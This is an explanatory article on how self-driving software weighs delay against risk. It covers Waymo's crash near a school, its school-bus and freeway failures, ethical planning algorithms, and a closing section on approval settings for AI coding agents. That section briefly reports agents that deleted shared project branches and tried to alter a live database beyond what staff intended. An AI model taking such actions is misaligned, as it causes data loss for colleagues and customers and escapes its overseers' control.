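So Waymo's claim is plausible for a human who was also driving at 17 mph, but a human driving at 13 mph would have stopped in time despite slower reactions. The taxi's half-second reaction time is a guess, but for any value from 0.2 to 1 second, the highest speed from which the human could have stopped is still about 13 or 14 mph.

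### Caution before the child appears

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, made this objection within days of the crash. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he similarly criticized companies that call a crash physically unavoidable without asking how a careful driver would have responded to the risk beforehand.

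Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo make the same distinction, separating a road user's ability to avoid entering a conflict from their response once they are in one. Their study measures only the response, so a good result would show that the software does well after a child appears, but not whether the car should have been going that fast when she did.

Concentrating on the response can even make more cautious driving look worse. When Waymo's software started braking earlier and harder for some crossing pedestrians, simulated collisions increased, although Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more conservative. Waymo kept the change, partly because the software still passed the test. A company that looked only at the collision count might have gone back to passing close to pedestrians.

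One can reasonably disagree with Koopman. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people driving in a school zone, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). A typical driver might well have passed the queue at 25 mph. It is also easy to name a safe speed once you know exactly where the child came out.

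But the danger was foreseeable. Waymo's list of basic test scenarios already included pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles, and the taxi had just stopped in front of the school. Riggs compares the taxi's driving with what many people do, while Koopman compares it with what a good driver would do. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats these as separate standards, with an always attentive driver between them. Waymo chose the attentive driver, and by that standard the taxi did well. Whether it was careful is still unclear without its speed profile and the video, which Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser, urged the company to release.

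Waymo (2026) introduced a model that might help, ReD (short for Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. According to the company, NIEON models when a person might react, while ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. ReD continually updates its predictions of what others will do and picks the action that best fits them. The preprint behind it, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), tested the approach in three quite different scenarios.

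To study caution in the Santa Monica case, Waymo would have to start the simulation well before the girl appeared and let the model driver, ReD, set its own speed. A simulation that started with ReD already beside the queue at 17 mph would again measure only reactions. Researchers would also have to decide how much weight ReD gives to the chance of a child appearing, so an outside body should be able to check that assumption.

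### What it costs to slow down

A car takes about 4 seconds longer to travel 100 metres at 13 mph than at 17 mph. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $21.80 an hour, 4 seconds of one person's time are worth about 2.5 cents. At $13.7 million per statistical life, slowing down is worth the delay if it cuts the chance of a death by more than about 1.8 in a billion each time the car passes.

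Suppose a child runs out on one pass in 100,000. Slowing to 13 mph would then be worth the delay if it lowered her chance of dying by at least about 1 in 5,600. Counting injuries as well would lower that threshold. Slowing down therefore looks justified outside a school at drop-off, though not on every street at every hour.

This taxi was empty, so the 4-second delay would have affected Waymo and whoever was waiting for the next ride, rather than a passenger in the car.

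Below a certain speed, slowing further gains little. A car doing 5 mph would take 27 seconds longer to cover the same 100 metres than one doing 13 mph, and in this case both the taxi and the attentive human would have stopped in time from 13 mph. The lower speed would help only if a child stepped out even closer to the car. A sensible rule might be to slow in proportion to how much of the road edge the car can't see and how likely children are to be there, then speed up again after passing the queue.

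### Careful, competent and legal

Britain's standard comes closest to Koopman's. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under British law, motorists already commit careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Highway Code advises driving slowly near schools and when passing parked vehicles. By this standard, quick reactions would not excuse a car that approached too fast, though a court might still think 17 mph slow enough. The Act's full scheme is not yet in operation, but in 2025 the government said it planned to introduce it in the second half of 2027.

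UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 motorway systems, likewise requires a system to minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. It provides two mathematical models of drivers for deciding which crashes such a driver could have prevented. Testers apply them when another car cuts in, when the car ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, and when the car ahead brakes. All three are sudden problems on roads without pedestrians, so the models offer little guidance on how to approach a school. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, which also uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark.

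The United States has no federal equivalent. Its vehicle safety standards mainly cover equipment, such as lights and brakes, and how it performs. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt the rules on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights for vehicles without a human driver, but none of these changes would set how slowly a car should pass a queue of parents. NHTSA can still treat dangerous driving by software as a defect, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops. In Santa Monica it is asking whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and a British court would ask much the same question.

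NHTSA's approach is flexible, but companies learn what "appropriate" means only after something has gone wrong. A regulator could instead require each company to publish how fast its cars drive near schools at drop-off time, and why. Engineers would still be free to design the software, and parents could see the trade-off before a crash.

### A good average

Overall, Waymo's cars seem to crash less often than human drivers. An insurers' study in July 2026 found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These figures cover different kinds of crashes, so they needn't agree.

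The crash rate is also a fairer measure than the number of crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. Many of the crashes are also trivial. By Waymo's figures, 43% of the collisions it reports to the federal government changed its car's speed by less than 1 mph.

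If robotaxis have 32 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, replacing human drivers with robotaxis would spare many people. Whether one crash in Santa Monica justifies taking the cars off the road depends partly on how many children human drivers would hit over the same distance.

But an average can hide a group for whom the cars are more dangerous. Suppose human drivers never hit workers in closed construction zones, and robotaxis add five such crashes to their 32. The total of 37 is still 63% below the human figure, and most people are safer, but road workers, who may never ride in a robotaxi, are less safe. An average also leaves out dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone, which is why school buses and closed freeways have caused Waymo so much trouble.

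### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may cross in front of it. A car that drives past the bus without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate.

In 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. An error that a single driver might make once in a lifetime can happen every week in a fleet that size.

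Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and recalled about 3,000 vehicles the following month. But by 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations to the company that school year, including some after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating in its area while children got on and off buses, until the company could guarantee its cars would obey the law. A district spokesman said Waymo refused. When CBS asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record.

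That record is a good reason to let the cars operate in general, but it doesn't justify refusing the district's request. A pause of a few hours a day would have inconvenienced some passengers and cost Waymo some fares, but it would have removed the danger to the pupils until the software worked. The pause would have carried some risk, because some of those passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Pausing still seems the better choice for a known fault that mainly endangers children.

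In one later failure, the software was cautious at first. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

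The remote worker was not driving the car, but that one word overrode its caution. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or have the car wait whenever its cameras and the worker disagree. Either rule would delay some passengers behind buses that had switched off their signals, but those delays are minor compared with the danger to a child.

In November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

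### Closed freeways

Waymo's freeway failures followed a similar pattern. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes one ride that month. The passenger, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and said the car sped up. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. A driver in a Level 2 car could have braked, but Slade and his fiancée could only wait until the taxi left the freeway.

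In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep going, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo reported more than a dozen such incidents and later resumed the service. Then, on 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

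The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said the department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problems. Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets, although California has no authority there. It is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

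Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and were largely isolated. It is right about the injuries, but "isolated" is harder to accept when three cars made the same mistake on the same day, after a recall for that mistake. Human errors are usually independent, since one driver missing a sign doesn't make the next one miss it, but cars running the same software can all fail in the same way at the same closure.

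A clean injury record also doesn't show that the danger was small. If each entry into a work zone had a 2% chance of injuring someone, 15 entries would end without an injury about 74% of the time. The crash rate wouldn't change until a car hit a worker. A regulator that waits for that rate to rise is using the workers to find out how dangerous the fault is.

The ban also has drawbacks, because it makes trips slower, especially to airports, and some passengers will switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous on the freeway overall. A narrower ban, covering only stretches with known roadworks, would have depended on accurate maps of every closure, or on the same software recognising the closures it had been missing. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Riggs and Koopman both welcomed the DMV's decision. Riggs still thought automated vehicles safer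 than human drivers overall, but said they often "can't understand context".

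## Writing the trade-off into the software

Outsiders cannot look up how long Waymo's software will delay a trip to lower the chance of hitting a child, but some researchers have published such trade-offs as formulas and code. At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, to share risk fairly among everyone on the road. They described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and a journal published the work in 2023.

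### How the Munich planner picks a path

The planner generates a large set of candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and estimates the risk each path would pose to every road user nearby. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, so that the car takes a path that exceeds a cap on risk only if nothing better is available. It calculates a penalty for each path in the best available level. The car follows the path with the lowest penalty for one time step, and the planner starts again.

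To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. Harm, the other part of the risk, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from American crash data. It depends on the angle and place of impact, on whether the person is inside a vehicle, and above all on how abruptly their speed changes. If road users A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v* and collide at an angle α, A's speed changes by

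Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the car's speed changes by less than 2 km/h and the pedestrian's by about 34 km/h, so nearly all the estimated harm falls on the pedestrian.

Each person's risk on a path is the highest value, at any moment along it, of the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible collision several times.

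Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left property damage out of their harm model, along with people's age, gender and quality of life. They also chose not to specify whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

### Three ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide by using part of the oncoming lane, or stay behind. The risks of serious injury in this table are invented and are given as chances in 100,000.

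| Path | Car's occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The planner's principle of least total risk uses the average risk, which is lower for passing close than for passing wide, even though the cyclist bears all the danger. The equality principle uses the average difference in risk between two people, and it strongly favours passing wide. If only these two principles counted, the planner would rank the wide pass above the close one once the weight on equality exceeded an eighth of the weight on total risk.

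To protect the worst-off, Geisslinger and colleagues add a term based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. It measures the worst harm anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely. If this is 0.3 for the cyclist in a close pass and 0.5 for the two drivers in a head-on collision, the term favours passing close.

Because this term leaves out probability, it would be thousands of times larger than the others in this example. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore shrink it by raising the worst harm to a power. With equal weights on all three principles, the planner chooses the close pass if the power is 10 and the wide pass if it is 15. So equal weights do not give the principles equal influence, and the choice of exponent can determine who bears the risk.

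Staying behind is safer than either way of overtaking. The car overtakes only because the full cost function also includes mobility and comfort. The weight on mobility serves the same purpose as the price of a minute in the motorway example.

The cap on acceptable risk works differently, because saving time cannot justify exceeding it. With a cap of 5 in 100,000 for any one person, the car could not pass close to the cyclist. With a cap of 2 in 100,000, it would have to stay behind the cyclist, however long the queue behind it grew. If every path exceeds the cap, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, without counting mobility or comfort.

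The last principle, responsibility, discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger. They may have broken a traffic rule, be driving a heavy vehicle, or be following another car, which puts them in the best position to avoid hitting it. The discount is always less than 100%, so their risk still counts in the planner's calculation.

This is the hardest of the principles to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life. The software would also give less weight to the safety of the girl in Santa Monica if it counted the way she crossed as breaking a rule. A good driver takes more care around children because they make mistakes, but a planner that ignores age everywhere cannot take that extra care.

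The formula also seems to contain an error. It averages the risk over all road users but subtracts the discounts without averaging them. With three road users, a discount of more than a third would make this part of the cost fall as the danger to the person at fault rose, which Geisslinger and colleagues specifically meant to prevent. The error may be only a slip in the notation, and anyone can find it because they published the formula.

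### Who bore the risk in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle and weighted the others equally.

The researchers compared the planners on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner left its own car with a similar risk to the selfish one, but greatly reduced the risk to people outside, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It moved some risk from them to the car's occupants, whose risk rose by less than the risk to people outside fell. Both planners were safer for everyone than the standard one.

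These risks are the planner's own estimates, and it was designed to reduce them, so the reduction is unsurprising. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and they showed a less clear advantage for the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, whereas a real cyclist might brake or wobble.

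The Technical University of Munich announced that it had so far validated the algorithm only in simulation and would test it on the street with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) kept the approach but reworked the network that predicts where other people will go. Every collision probability depends on those predictions.

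### Risk from the other driver's seat

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a more recent successor, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) question whose risk the planner is estimating. They give the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and then moves in front of it. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver sees a car appear suddenly.

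Their planner therefore makes two risk estimates for each pair of road users, one from the automated car's point of view and one from the other road user's. The second includes a guess at how well that person can predict what the automated car will do. An egoistic setting minimises only the first estimate, an altruistic setting only the second, and a collective setting the average of the two.

They tested these settings in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the automated car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how predictable the car was to them. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. In the T-junction scenarios, the collective car travelled only about 1% less far on average than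 the egoistic one.

Pure altruism did worse than the collective setting. It put the automated car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer, and at T-junctions it cut the distance travelled by up to 11%.

Tolksdorf and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that the Munich planner accounts for none of the differences in risk between road users, since its harm formula treats a heavy car and a pedestrian very differently. They are right that it leaves out what other people can see. However, they had to assign other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. Like the Munich team, they used simulated road users who did not react. A driver startled when a car cuts in may be in no more physical danger than before. Her alarm is a reason not to cut in, but it is a different harm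 from a broken leg, and a single figure for risk can hide that difference.

### A crosswalk the car cannot see

The Munich group did not set its weights, saying that they should come from a social consensus. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) at Stanford worked from stated values towards numbers. They named safety, legality and mobility as the values human drivers balance, then built a controller that sets a car's speed as it approaches a partly hidden crosswalk.

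*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes an early version of such software, for a crosswalk where a large vehicle may hide a pedestrian. The controller continually updates its estimate of the probability that somebody is crossing, based on what the sensors detect and how much of the road they cannot see. It then sets the car's speed between 0% and 100% of the desired speed, in steps of 10%, to collect the most points.

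| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of its path | +100 |
| The car does not yield to a pedestrian | −50 |
| The car exceeds 6 m/s when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 |

Six metres per second is about 13 mph. In the Santa Monica calculation, an attentive human could just have stopped from roughly that speed.

Thornton simulated a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle. A simpler controller slowed the car in proportion to how much of the road was hidden. The car slowed down beside the parked vehicle, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. With Thornton's own controller, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and crept so close to the parked vehicle that it could no longer steer round it. She judged her controller too conservative. A stuck car does not hit anyone, but it blocks the road, and impatient drivers behind it may overtake when they cannot see past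 the parked vehicle either.

This result would be hard to predict from the points. The reward for finishing the trip is twice the penalty for failing to yield, which makes the controller look reckless. But the penalty can apply repeatedly while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and the controller starts out assuming a 50% chance that somebody is there. So before a regulator or a parent can judge a car, its engineers need to publish the weights and the assumptions around them, and show how the car behaves.

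Thornton and colleagues later ran a version of the controller on an experimental car on a closed course. In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton also tested a steering controller on a two-lane road with an obstacle and a double yellow line, much like Lin's example of the fallen branch. She connected an ethics of duties with mathematical rules, and an ethics of consequences with costs. A car that treats the yellow line as an absolute rule waits behind the branch, but a car that assigns a cost to crossing the line will cross once the delay is long enough to outweigh that cost.

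### Mobileye's minimum gap

The driver-assistance company Mobileye built a rule-based safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based it on one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, although other drivers may still crash into it.

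RSS has five basic rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must not take the right of way when others have not given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting a car from behind, the formula for the minimum gap is

*d* = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead).

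- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_own is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_lead is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The formula covers a dangerous case, in which the front car brakes at its assumed maximum rate while the rear car is still accelerating. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

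Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s². The table also shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car's assumed braking | Front car's assumed braking | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
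| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,330 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 53 m | 1,880 |
| 6 m/s² | Stops instantly | 98 m | 1,050 |

Changing the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the gap and nearly doubles the number of cars the lane can carry. Choosing that number is therefore an ethical choice, even though the formula contains no price for time and no weight for anyone's life.

If the software overestimates how hard a car can brake, people can be hurt. Suppose a carmaker assumes its car can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s². If it is following at 42 metres when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it can hit that car at about 65 km/h. The people in front had no say in the assumption, although they too benefit if the motorway carries more traffic.

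Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that normal traffic would be impossible if a car had to treat every vehicle ahead as though it could stop instantly. They conclude that regulators should set the values in RSS, because those values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

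The main strength of RSS is that engineers can prove claims about its safety. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to show that cars following the rules for speed and distance along a lane do not collide. The proof holds only if its assumptions do, so it does not guarantee the safety of people in front of a car whose worn tyres keep it from braking as hard as assumed.

The formula also leaves out how badly a collision would hurt someone. At the same speeds and braking, it sets the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry. The Munich planner would account for the greater harm to the motorcyclist, but it would be harder to prove than with the formula that the car would never hit him.

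Mobileye may also let customers influence how its cars drive. In WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz said the software could make a sports car drive more aggressively and a minivan prioritize safety. If a regulator fixed the values in the formula, a sporty style could still change how quickly the car accelerates, but not how closely it may follow other cars. If carmakers could change those values too, buyers would be choosing how much risk to impose on people in the car in front, as they do with Tesla's speed profiles.

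### How people share out risk

If the weights should come from a social consensus, it helps to know what people would choose. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how an automated car should drive. The participants were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, rather than simply choosing whatever best avoided a collision.

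Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a follow-up study that suggests they had not misunderstood the risks. Most respondents knew that a position in the middle had the lowest total risk of a collision. The researchers concluded that people would accept a higher chance of a collision, even for themselves, so that fewer people would be involved if one happened.

This is evidence against designing a car only to avoid collisions, but not necessarily against the Munich planner's principle of least total risk. Under that principle, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over everyone involved. A car that moves away from a group of cyclists and towards a single car may be more likely to hit something and still do less harm on average.

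In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences. Cyclists did not differ significantly from other participants either. If these findings hold up, regulators in different countries could perhaps agree on common weights more easily than the arguments about trolley problems suggest.

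But people moving a car on a screen face no real risk. Bonnefon and his colleagues found that the people they surveyed praised cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, yet preferred not to buy them. The two results may be compatible, because accepting a slightly higher risk is much easier than accepting certain death.

In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo and Möck (2024) see a role for such evidence in regulation but also examine how regulators could misuse it. One danger is that most drivers could prefer a weight that puts road workers at greater risk.

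### What Germany ruled out

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life ahead of animals and property. They prohibit any distinction between people by personal features such as age or gender when a crash is unavoidable. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, though the commission accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Under the rules, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles also forbids software to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

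The Munich planner complies with the ban on personal features, and Geisslinger and colleagues also read the German code as supporting their aim of balancing risks. The rule against sacrificing uninvolved people is harder to reconcile with a principle of least total risk, which could favour steering a car towards one pedestrian on the pavement to protect the car's two occupants.

If a fleet made a million close passes like the one in the cyclist example, each with a 9 in 100,000 risk of serious injury, about 90 cyclists would be seriously injured. The engineers could predict that number in advance, but not who would be hurt. A defender of the planner could reasonably say that so small a risk on a single trip is not a sacrifice, but across a fleet the planner needs both the equality principle and the cap to respect the German rule. The cap protects an individual more reliably because no gain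 to other people can outweigh it.

### Uncertain harm and legal blame

The most obvious objection to these designs is that nobody can estimate harm accurately. In the cyclist example, minimising total risk alone favours the close pass, but the wide pass becomes better if the true harm to the cyclist is just over a third higher than the model's estimate. The Munich planner also accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go. It assumes that the car has detected everyone correctly and will follow its chosen path exactly. The case of Uber's car in Tempe shows that this can be dangerous.

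Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, thought severity was the most morally difficult part of any such calculation, because it requires a common scale for death, injury and property damage. He added that a car has no real way to compare its options without some ethical guidance. When the estimates are poor, it is better to add a margin for error, particularly for people outside the car, than to leave harm out of the calculation.

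Carmakers may worry more about lawsuits. Goodall pointed out that engineers write the logic behind a car's decision months or years before the crash. If a car hits a child and its code contains a number for weighing a child's safety against four seconds of delay, the family's lawyer can show that number to a jury.

Tesla's rolling stops suggest that this worry is realistic. The software specified exactly when a car could roll through a stop sign, so NHTSA could object to those conditions without waiting for an injury. A system that had learned the same behavior from human drivers would have been harder to investigate, because its code would have contained no rule for it.

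This legal risk gives a carmaker a reason to avoid writing its weights down, but it does little to justify the public allowing that. Uber's one-second delay was a definite number, so investigators could identify it and Uber could remove it. A company that avoids numbers still makes the trade-off and may find it harder to correct. Regulators could reduce the legal risk by setting some of the values themselves, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose for the minimum gap. A carmaker that used the official figure would have a better defence in court, and anyone who thought the figure too low could campaign to change it.

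Holstein and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, object that putting moral principles into algorithms only moves the problem into engineering without solving it. Their objection holds for the Munich formula, which cannot determine how much weight equality should get. Moving the problem is still useful if it replaces a vague promise to drive safely with a number that people outside the company can dispute.

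### Weights nobody can read

Many newer systems learn to drive largely from recordings of people driving. A neural network trained this way may have millions of parameters, none of which represents the value of saving a minute or of avoiding an injury to a cyclist. The network still learns a trade-off between time and safety from the drivers it copies, including some who speed past schools.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that systems built from data cannot explain their actions, and that after a death people need to know the reason. They also doubt that test driving can make up for this. They calculate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. Mobileye promotes a rule-based model, so it has an interest in the argument. The target is also very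 strict, about a thousand times safer than human drivers by the paper's figures, and a regulator could accept a less ambitious one on much less evidence.

Researchers can also estimate how a learned system weighs time against safety from its behaviour, much as Ashenfelter and Greenstone inferred a value of life from American speed limits. They could simulate thousands of streets with different chances of a hidden child and record when the car slows. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph over 100 metres loses one person about 2.5 cents' worth of time. If the car slowed only where this cut the chance of a death by at least 1 in 100 million, its behaviour would imply a value of about $2.5 million per life, less than a fifth of the official American figure.

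The test results might differ from street to street. A car might slow down a lot beside parked vans and hardly at all beside a hedge, because the drivers in its training data did the same. That would be useful for regulators to know, but to correct it, engineers would have to retrain the network rather than change one number. They would then have to check that retraining had not made the car's driving worse somewhere else.

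Designers can put explicit principles into the training instead. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In its ethical mode, the training penalises both high average risk and large differences in risk between road users, two of the principles in the Munich planner. In its selfish mode, the training counts only the risk to the car itself. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that design choices in the mathematics of how such vehicles learn matter far more morally than the trolley problem. Anyone can read a training penalty, but the trained system may not follow it in situations that were not part of its training.

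Another option is to let a neural network propose how to drive and have a separate, simpler program reject any proposal that breaks a fixed rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can supply such rules because it does not depend on how the rest of the software works. A regulator could then set a minimum following distance and check that every car kept it. The network would still set the distance for passing a cyclist, unless there were a rule for that too.

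## Outside driving: software agents that ask for approval

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a computer to reach a goal set by a user, such as fixing a bug. It asks the user for approval before some of these actions. Each request takes a few seconds of the user's time, but any action the agent takes without asking carries some risk.

Other people may bear that risk. Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of cases where its agents went further than its staff intended. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of a project. Another tried to alter a live database. An engineer could have answered a question first in a few seconds, while colleagues or customers can lose data because of a mistake of this kind.

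Unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's actions, and four waited indefinitely for approval. The Xiaomi driver had about two seconds to respond. A developer can study a command for ten minutes, but the number of requests is a problem for her.

### From every step to none

The settings below come from Anthropic and from a survey of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

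| Setting | What the user approves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Each command and file change | Constant interruptions |
| Standing permission | Anything she has not already allowed | A broad rule may cover commands she never considered |
| Plan approval | The plan, but not each step | A step may turn out differently from what she expected |
| Sandbox | Actions that reach outside an isolated area | Takes effort to set up, and blocks tasks that need a network |
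| Automated check | Very little, because a second program blocks risky actions | The check makes mistakes |
| No approval | Nothing | No protection |

Standing permissions can end up removing approval without the user noticing. A developer who tires of approving Python scripts may tell the agent to run any Python script without asking, although a script can do almost anything on her computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were about as broad as the developer's. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

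Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar range by the role it leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
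| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off switch |

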